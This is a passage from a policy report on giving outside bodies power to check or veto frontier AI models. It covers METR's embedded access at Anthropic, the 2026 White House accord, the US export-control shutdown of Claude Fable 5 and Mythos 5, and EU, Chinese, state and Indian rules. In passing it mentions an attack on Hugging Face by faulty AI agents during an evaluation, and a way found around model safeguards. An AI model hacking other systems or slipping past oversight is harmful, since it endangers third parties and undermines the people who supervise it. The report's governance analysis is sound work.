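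METR had reviewed Anthropic's work before, with less access. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an earlier statement that METR had done informal trials with Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies but had no formal arrangement with any of them. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts of its report, including an unredacted version. The reviewers could criticise Anthropic's argument, but for many factual claims they had to assume that the company was answering in good faith.

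By mid-October 2026 Anthropic had started to carry out its new commitment. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, says six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

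Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly question without revealing the withheld information. Only METR has this level of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic plans a tier between the two, in which evaluators would see less than METR but could publish without approval.

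Reuters also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. OpenAI's embedded assessors, announced in November, have narrower access, according to the researchers who criticised that programme.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, written a month before Anthropic published its terms, Gyges (2026) doubted that METR could restrain the company, arguing that METR has too few staff and that some of them are too close to people at the AI companies. METR had itself disclosed that some of its staff have these social ties and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. Gyges thinks many METR employees would fail the independence test that an accountant must pass before auditing a client.

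The October terms address part of this criticism, because Anthropic gave up control over METR's conclusions, but not Gyges's point that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. A bank supervisor can call on the power of the state if the bank ignores her, while METR can publish its conclusions and, if necessary, leave.

thezvi called the commitment excellent but thinks that it has not entirely survived "contact with reality", because companies have intellectual property to hide even when they mean well. That reason is genuine. A stolen training method could help a less careful developer catch up, so some limits on access may reduce risk. But the design of a model can also affect how easy it is to monitor, and METR can't see the design.

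Even without a veto, outside evaluators could have made a difference at OpenAI on 27 June. With access like METR's at Anthropic, they might have noticed the suspicious activity and asked why the evaluation was continuing. The responders would then have had to justify continuing to someone outside OpenAI. Publication alone would probably have been too slow, since the attack began about two weeks later.

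Evaluators are perhaps more useful in the race between companies. In his September essay, Amodei calls them the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. If each company had an evaluator who could confirm the other's training dates, neither could gain two rounds by continuing in secret. In the repeated game, this lowers the required value of d from 0.63 to 0.4. The evaluators would need comparable access at every serious rival, but they would not need to stop anyone.

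### What did companies promise in the White House accord?

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 extended some of these arrangements to more companies. President Trump signed the one-page document with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Hindustan Times article *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign.

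The companies agreed to four layers of oversight:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses them.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

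The first layer includes preventing models from hacking into other systems, so the accord covers the kind of failure that occurred in July, and it also applies before release. But none of the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* gives the auditor a right to halt training or a release. The board committee must ensure that the company remedies problems, which could include stopping a model if the directors think it necessary. OpenAI had accepted a stronger check in 2025, when it gave its Safety and Security Committee an approval right.

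Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord establishes no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. A company can therefore choose its own auditor and agree with it on what to examine. Two companies could both comply with the accord even if one had six people reading its internal records and the other received only a short annual visit.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That summary understates the role of outside auditing, though the company still chooses the auditor.

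A public promise can have some effect even if no court enforces it. Anthropic cited the accord when it announced METR's access two weeks later, and a company that fails to appoint an auditor will have to explain why its rivals have one. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, and the text allows these steps to be made law later. In the game, however, a penalty for breaking the accord works only if it outweighs the gain from releasing first, and embarrassment may not be a large enough penalty.

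### Could records, whistleblowers or lawsuits fill the gap?

Published decision records would address secrecy directly. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a record that would cover more than the final release, because earlier choices, such as which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor, can make a release almost inevitable. A record from 27 June would have shown who chose to continue, what evidence they had, and whether anyone had objected beforehand.

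An outside supervisor would read the full record, and the public would get a summary. A company could withhold sensitive contents if it stated a reason and a period, but it could not hide that the record existed. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want companies to report when someone last used or tested their power to stop a system. If nobody ever has, they would rather the company admit it than describe its procedure.

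A company could start publishing summaries without waiting for its rivals, and it would not have to slow down or disclose what its models can do. But Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that a record has little value if it has no consequences. Staff could also add an objection after the decision, so the record would show dissent that could not have affected it.

Whistleblowers can reveal what a company leaves out of its records. California's frontier AI law bars developers from punishing employees who work on severe risks and report a substantial danger to the authorities. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. These protections make speaking up safer, but an employee still has to recognise the danger in time. Daniel Kokotajlo revealed Microsoft's unapproved test of GPT-4 in India about two years after it happened.

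Employees also speak publicly about broader risks. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the laboratories of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, stayed, but he put the risk that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 per cent and said the company did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. Within days of Coxon's resignation, Amodei called for a slower pace, though it is unclear whether the resignation influenced him.

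Liability comes closest to the penalty in the game, because a court can make a company pay for harm caused by its carelessness. In the passages of his November essay that thezvi quotes, Amodei argues that complying with a future AI law should not protect companies from this liability. He also says liability alone is not enough, and thezvi agrees on both points.

The expected penalty can easily be too small. In the game, even a guaranteed fine of $1 million, the maximum per violation under California's law, would deter an early release only if each unit was worth less than $500,000, but a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Damages for a real catastrophe could be far larger than the fine, but they might exceed everything the company owns, and victims would have to prove that the company's carelessness caused the harm.

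Courts also base damages on the harm done, which understates the seriousness of a near miss. Amodei wrote in September that the attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, but that a more capable group of agents with similar faults could have been catastrophic. A lawsuit over the July attack would therefore cost OpenAI very little relative to the danger the attack revealed.

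## Which governments can already stop an AI system, and how have they done it?

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both worldwide that evening, three days after launching them. The government had never stopped a frontier model before, and no AI law gave it that power. It used export controls, which it normally applies to goods and technical information leaving the country.

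Some other governments have powers written for AI. China requires a security assessment and registration before a company launches a public chatbot. The European Union can demand that a company withdraw a model it has already released. California and New York require companies to disclose risks and report incidents, but neither state's frontier AI law lets an official block a release. India required permission to release some models in 2024 but dropped the requirement after two weeks.

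### What had the White House ruled out?

Anthropic had restricted its first Mythos model to a limited set of partners because of the model's hacking abilities. *The week that changed AI*, Nolan's (2026) reconstruction for Fortune, reports that unease surged inside the national security agencies when the company began offering more firms access. The agencies could object, but no law required Anthropic to wait for their consent.

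At the time, federal testing depended on voluntary agreements. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In May the White House was considering a broader review that would not necessarily block a model. Hatheway objected in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026) that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight, and that a working group designed with the companies under review would not be independent.

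President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, setting up a framework for the government to vet the most advanced models for up to a month before their public release. Developers could choose whether to take part, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns*. The policy analyst Dean Ball, who reprints section 3(c) of the order in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, points out that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The testing programme was not due to exist until July.

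On paper, then, a company could release a model without the government's approval. But section 3(c) limits only what section 3 authorises, not the government's powers under other laws, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those powers.

### From a phone call to a shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. On the same day it gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a few trusted partners for cyber defence.

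The government knew the launch was coming, according to accounts from Anthropic's side. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had given notice several times and the government had not objected. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, cites a person close to the company who made the stronger claim that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

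Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, and Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. According to Nolan, Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models. Axios reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

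Accounts of 12 June differ. An administration official says the government spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic says the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

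In a letter to Anthropic, Howard Lutnick required the company, "until further notice", to apply for a licence before providing either model to any foreign destination or to any foreign person, wherever that person was. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if it failed to comply (*Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, Bloomberg report in Business Standard).

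Export lawyers call this an "is-informed" letter. It lets the Commerce Department tell a single company that it needs a licence, effective immediately and without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department sends such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Those letters usually concern particular buyers, but this one covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States.

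Bloomberg reported that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions, while Reuters reported that he cited a risk of diversion to military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. Both reports could be right if he named the type of risk without giving the facts behind it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complains about the missing facts, saying that the company had received only verbal evidence and had to work out for itself which report had prompted the order.

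### Why did a limit on foreigners shut the models down for everyone?

American export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Under Lutnick's letter, a Canadian using Fable 5 in Chicago therefore needed a licence, just as a user in Toronto did.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note for corporate clients, warned that firms that had built Fable 5 into their own software could lose service even if all their staff were American. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

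The order also restricted internal deployment, which most AI rules do not cover. Anthropic's foreign employees could no longer use the two models, and Ball mentions accounts that the company suspended all internal use to avoid a breach. Because the restriction depended on who was using the model, an American engineer could lawfully have kept using Mythos 5 for work that a Canadian colleague had to stop, even though the danger from the work was the same. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) adds that shutting out foreign staff could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

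### Was the danger serious enough?

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who still advises the president, made most of the public case for the order. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports his account that the administration asked Amodei to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, that Amodei refused, and that the government acted reluctantly. Sacks said the weakness gave users something that worked like a cyber weapon. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* quotes a senior official who called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

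The government may have had another motive for the export controls. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports a concern that an organisation had already gained access to Mythos when it should not have, though it was unclear which organisation or how. If the concern was justified, it would explain the choice of export controls better than a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards does. The government did not publish evidence for it.

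Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had the abilities shown in the report. It also argued that no developer can yet make safeguards that are impossible to bypass. If one narrow bypass were enough for a recall, the company wrote, that standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

Outside experts mostly sided with Anthropic on the technical question. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

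Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that several less capable models had found the same software flaws in the company's tests, and that CAISI's researchers considered the company's safeguards extraordinarily strong. Both claims come from an interested party, though CAISI could have contradicted them.

The company was probably right that the reported weakness added little danger. But officials did not have these results on 12 June, and they had been told for months that a Mythos model without safeguards was too dangerous for the public. Suspending a hosted model for a few days to check a credible warning is a reasonable precaution, because the company can switch it back on. Keeping it offline for almost three weeks is harder to justify if the warning concerned something older models could already do.

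### How did the two models come back?

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Mythos 5 no longer needed a licence in certain cases. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the exemptions, which covered organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed offline. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first because the government could list everyone who would get it.

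OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on the same day, but only to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. OpenAI had agreed to this at the government's request, although no licence requirement forced it to. Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) quotes the company as saying that such a process should not become the long-term default. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the case for extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*.

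Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then the company had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It reported that the classifier stopped the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

Anthropic also accepted three conditions. It would look for and address security risks in the models, work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models*, a New York Times report in Deccan Herald, adds that the Commerce Department reserved the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

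The condition on future models goes further than the original order, which named only two models. Anthropic separately promised to give government evaluators early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to lend them technical staff and computing power. None of these published promises covers what happens if the government tests a model and then asks Anthropic not to release it. Anthropic could refuse, but it now knows that the government can quickly send another letter.

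### Did the government have the legal power?

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, finds some factual basis for the second ground in the models' reported hacking abilities, but no precedent for using that ground against every foreign person regardless of country.

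The main dispute is whether someone who uses a model through the internet has received an export. The user gets only an answer, while the model's weights stay on the company's servers. The Commerce Department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought the department lacked that power.

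According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the department could answer that giving a rival access to a model amounts to handing over the technology, because the rival can send it millions of questions and train a copy on the answers, a method known as distillation. The essay replies that under existing export rules, sharing a program in the form that a computer runs does not count as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can similarly use it to reconstruct part of the original code.

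Rozenshtein suggests that a model's answers might instead be controlled technology if they contain information needed to build a cyber weapon. That would avoid the question of whether access is an export, since the user plainly receives the answer. But the Harvard essay points out that Lutnick restricted the models themselves, without identifying any dangerous answers. Rozenshtein calls the government's authority plausible, while the Harvard essay calls it novel and uncertain.

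A court ruling was unlikely to settle the question quickly. The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, so the court probably had little left to block.

R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects on more practical grounds that export controls work only where physical chokepoints exist. Anthropic's servers did give the government a chokepoint, as the shutdown within hours showed. The objection is much stronger for published weights.

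### How good a veto was it?

The order was very effective at stopping a company. Anthropic obeyed the same evening, even though it disagreed, had a valuation of $965 billion and was preparing to sell shares to the public. It could not dismiss Lutnick or wait for his term to end. No internal body in the AI industry has publicly stopped a launched model that its management wanted to keep available.

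The order was weaker on its standard, because no published rule set how serious a flaw had to be before the government would act. An official told Axios that models at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration, and that no other company's model had passed that level. Yet weeks earlier Sacks had argued that GPT-5.5 was about as capable as Mythos, and had praised OpenAI for releasing it widely. Companies could not tell from these statements whether their next models needed permission.

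Anthropic has since begun to draft a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners for rating ways around a model's safeguards. It would score each one on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easily others can discover it. The Amazon finding would presumably have scored low on the first measure. Officials could have used such a scale on 12 June to decide whether a fix was urgent enough to justify a shutdown, although a scale drafted by the developers would need an independent check.

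The evidence also reached officials by accident, when Jassy raised it on a call about another subject, and the decision followed within about a day. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau that administers export controls, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required. Speed is valuable in an emergency, but such a review might have brought CAISI's knowledge of the safeguards into the decision sooner. It would also have been a check on the companies that called the White House, since some of them may have competed with Anthropic.

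Anthropic's formal remedy was to apply for a licence from the department that had imposed the requirement. It could also have sued, but the models would have stayed offline during the case unless a judge intervened. Negotiation was quicker, and it let the government ask for promises about future models that went beyond fixing the original flaw.

The letter had no expiry date, and the initial demand to fix the flaw or withdraw the model included no criteria for an adequate fix. Since no safeguard is perfect, someone had to decide how much protection was enough. The department evidently accepted the new classifier along with Anthropic's other commitments, but another developer could not use that decision as a precedent because the department published no test.

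A power with so few rules also raises suspicion about why officials use it. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. Rozenshtein notes that the order could look like part of a campaign to punish Anthropic, though Amazon's warning gave officials an unrelated reason to act. Just Security suggests that the department could have ended the speculation by explaining the threat, what would resolve it, and whether other models posed the same problem.

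Other companies adjusted quickly. The administration pressed Meta to submit its models for review, and one person told Axios that the country now had "a de-facto licensing regime". On 30 June officials were still working out how companies should submit models and which standards they would have to meet. The White House accord that six companies signed in September is voluntary too.

In Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, Adam Gleave, who leads the safety research firm FAR.AI, calls the government's approach "very ad hoc". In the same article, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner argues that approval before release will always face pressure to move fast. She proposes assessing the most capable models inside each company regularly, perhaps every quarter, whether or not a launch is planned.

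### The European Union's power to withdraw a model

The EU's AI Act has applied in stages since 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Companies don't need the Commission's approval to release a model. Under Article 93, the Commission may ask a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

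The Commission may require a provider to reduce a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk from the most capable models, only after its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". For restriction, withdrawal or recall, Article 93 requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission would probably still evaluate the model first, because it would need evidence if the provider challenged the measure in court. Under Article 92, it can demand access to the model for this evaluation and appoint independent experts.

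The article calls these measures requests, but a company that ignores one can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with an annual turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion. That would deter most launches, but a company that expected to earn much more from a few months' lead might decide to pay the fine. Lutnick's letter, by contrast, carried the threat of criminal penalties.

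The procedure is much gentler than the American one, in which Anthropic got 90 minutes' warning and no written evidence. The Commission may start with a "structured dialogue", and if the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer binding. Anthropic's promises of 30 June would fit this arrangement well. EU product-safety rules, which the Act extends to these cases, also entitle a company to know the exact grounds for a measure and normally give it at least ten working days to respond before the measure takes effect. The Commission can shorten that period in an emergency.

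It is doubtful that Article 93 of the EU AI Act covers internal deployment. Its powers of restriction, withdrawal and recall apply to models that a company has put on the market, and the Act generally does not cover research, testing and development before then. A company that used a model only to help build its successor could argue that there was nothing to withdraw.

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI promise to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise they must reduce the risks first, and if necessary hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The company makes this judgement itself. It must give the EU's AI Office a report on the model by the time of release, but doesn't have to wait for a reply. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025.

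The best-known case of a European government stopping an AI system relied on privacy law, before the AI Act existed. On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. OpenAI restored access about four weeks later, after adding privacy information, a way for people to object to the use of their data, and an age check. The authority could not shut ChatGPT down for users elsewhere, and it was concerned with personal data and children, not with what the model might help someone build. Still, it used a general power to get specific changes from a large company.

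### China's approval before public launch

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, come closest to requiring government approval before launch. Providers whose services can influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. In practice, this includes providers of chatbots for the general public, and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, treats registration of the model as a condition of launch.

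Baidu had kept its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in limited release since March 2023 and opened it to the public on 31 August, sixteen days after China's generative AI rules took effect. By the end of 2024, the regulator had registered 302 generative AI services. It publishes the services it approves but not those it rejects or leaves pending, so outsiders can't calculate how often it blocks one.

Chinese authorities give companies a written standard. Technical guidance from 2024 lists 31 risks, from content that violates "core socialist values" to discrimination and breaches of commercial secrecy. A company must test its model on one set of questions it should refuse and another it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first set and no more than 5 per cent of the second, so a company cannot pass with a model that refuses almost everything.

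These tests measure what a chatbot tells the public much more than whether a model could help with a cyberattack or escape control. The Interim Measures also exclude organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so a Chinese company could use an unregistered model for its own research, just as an American one can use an unreleased model. The authorities can order a provider to suspend its service if a violation is serious or the provider refuses to correct it. They can also ask for technical measures against foreign services that break the rules.

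A launch gate like this protects the government from political surprises and gives it time to look at a product, but it would come too late to prevent harm during training and testing, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

### What can American states do?

California's frontier AI law took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, by the time they release a new frontier model, a report on its risks. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Usually every three months, they must also send the office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

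That last duty gives California more regular information about internal deployment than most governments get. But the emergency services office can't order a developer to stop, and the attorney general can only seek fines after a violation, so a company could report an alarming result and release the model the next day.

New York came closer to a ban in 2025, when legislators passed a version of the RAISE Act that prohibited large developers from releasing a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The attorney general could have enforced this in court, so a judge could in effect have stopped a launch. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul removed the prohibition and brought the law closer to California's. The final version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours and creates an oversight office in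 the state's financial regulator. It gives neither the office nor the attorney general the power to approve or refuse a model.

Toner calls these two laws and a third in Illinois a good first step. She thinks the country still needs a federal agency with enough technical skill to examine what companies are building and how they test it.

### India's two-week permission rule

In February 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot gave an answer about Prime Minister Narendra Modi that angered Indian ministers. On 1 March, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued an advisory to internet platforms. It required anyone offering an "under-testing" or unreliable AI model to users in India to get the government's explicit permission first, and it gave platforms 15 days to report what they had done to comply.

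The advisory did not explain how to apply, how officials would judge an application or how long they would take. Almost any AI model is unreliable in some respects, so the rule could have covered nearly the whole industry. After investors and founders complained, a minister said the advisory was aimed at large platforms, not start-ups. Lawyers doubted that an advisory could create a binding duty to get permission.

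On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with one that dropped the need for permission and asked platforms to label models that might give unreliable answers. No company is known to have received or been refused permission in the two weeks before the change. India's rule was too broad and vague for the government to administer, whereas China had prepared a registration process and tests before requiring companies to use them.

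### The existing powers compared

| Power | Before or after release? | Internal deployment covered? | Who decides? | Appeal | Used so far? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export-control letter | Either; after release in June 2026 | Yes, for foreign employees | Commerce Department | Licence application to the same department; federal courts | Yes, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| US voluntary testing (Executive Order 14409) | Before | Aimed at release | The company | Not needed, since the company can decline | No power to refuse |
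| EU AI Act, Article 93 | After | Probably not | European Commission | EU courts | No public case known |
| EU data protection law | After, in Italy's case | Where it involves personal data | National data protection authorities | National courts | Yes, ChatGPT in Italy in 2023 |
| China's assessment and registration | Before | No | Cyberspace Administration of China | No special procedure in the Interim Measures | Yes, routinely; refusals are not published |
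| California's frontier AI law | Reports by the time of release; fines after | Reporting only | The company | Courts, against a fine | No power to refuse |
| New York's RAISE Act | Disclosure duties; fines after | No power to stop it | The company | Courts, against a fine | Not yet in force; no power to refuse |
| India's advisory of 1 March 2024 | Before | No | Central government | None specified | Withdrawn after two weeks |

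## How could an outside body be given a veto, and what speaks against it?

On 10 June 2026, two days before the US government forced Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, Anthropic proposed a law that would let the government block dangerous AI models. Members of the House of Representatives introduced a bill with an emergency version of that power in July, and in November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more than the company had in June. Congress had passed none of these proposals by the end of November. They differ on how much the government would have to prove before blocking a model, and on whether it could block a model that the company never releases.

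### What did Anthropic propose in June?

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* summarises a framework for models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The framework would apply only to companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. It covers four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. Companies would test their own models, publish the results, and have at least one qualified independent evaluator publish a review.

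Under the framework, the government could "block or deter" the deployment of a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm. Blocking would stop the release, while deterrence would rely on fines tied to the company's worldwide revenue, so a company could choose to pay them and release the model anyway. The framework also lets lawmakers start with a lighter approach and tighten it as models improve, so the first version of such a law might contain no veto.

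In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the essay he published alongside the framework, Amodei proposes a system based on the FAA's certification of aircraft. A government agency could test AI models itself, or the government could authorise and inspect private organisations that do the testing. Either way, the government would decide whether a model could be deployed. Amodei wants this power limited to the four risks, with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

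Amodei says he did not ask for this earlier because, in 2023 and 2024, Anthropic expected serious risks but did not know what form they would take or how to test for them. A law might have imposed useless paperwork and missed the real danger, so the company supported laws that only required disclosure. He thinks the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos models have since resolved the uncertainty about the risks.

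OpenAI published its own proposal eight days before Anthropic's. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal cannot block deployment, so its review is advisory.

### What would Amodei's five principles add?

Anthropic's June proposal gave the government a say over deployment. The outline that Amodei published on 30 November would also cover training and internal use. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* and InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) describe the five principles:

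1. Companies would have to assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, as well as the risks of releasing it.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
3. Evaluators with access similar to an employee's would work inside each company.
4. A much more capable model could not help improve future models for an initial period of 60 to 90 days.
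5. The government could block training or deployment if a model's capabilities passed set limits without matching progress on safety.

The fifth principle would allow a veto before a model exists. It is also the hardest to write into law, because someone would have to define both the capability limits and the amount of safety progress that matches them.

The waiting period is easier to define. Anthropic's own wait ends after 14 days, but a qualified agency could extend the one Amodei proposes and keep a model out of AI research for as long as the agency had doubts. If the agency didn't act before the period ended, the company could start using the model for that research on day 61 or day 91. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

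Amodei still rejects a pause in AI development as neither feasible nor desirable. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, responded that slowing down is not enough and that Congress should ban AI too powerful for humans to control. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have drafted a bill to do so. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), their summary defines superintelligence partly as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance. A ban would still require a gatekeeper to test each new model and decide whether it met that definition.

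### What could the government stop under the FRONTIER Act?

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) combines regular outside review with an emergency power to stop a model. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, lead the effort behind it.

The review would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. Each would have to hire a verification organisation licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The verifier could question staff, examine systems and read unredacted records, and its review would cover internal use as well as release. It would report to the company and the government at least every six months.

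The verifier could recommend changes but could not stop anything. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. An emergency order would go through these steps:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary finding and gives the company a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the danger is too immediate.
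2. A provisional order takes effect as soon as the company receives it and lasts at most 45 days.
3. The company has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and has to show adequate evidence for the order.
4. The Secretary can then issue a final order for 90 days, with written reasons, and can renew it only by making a new finding.
5. The company can challenge the final order in a federal court in Washington, but the order stays in force unless the court suspends it.

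Every order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, which Lutnick's letter to Anthropic did not. A company that disobeyed could face a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to 10 years.

Under the bill, a company could release a model without prior approval, and it would be up to the Secretary to find an imminent catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk means a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It is imminent when it is "present or impending".

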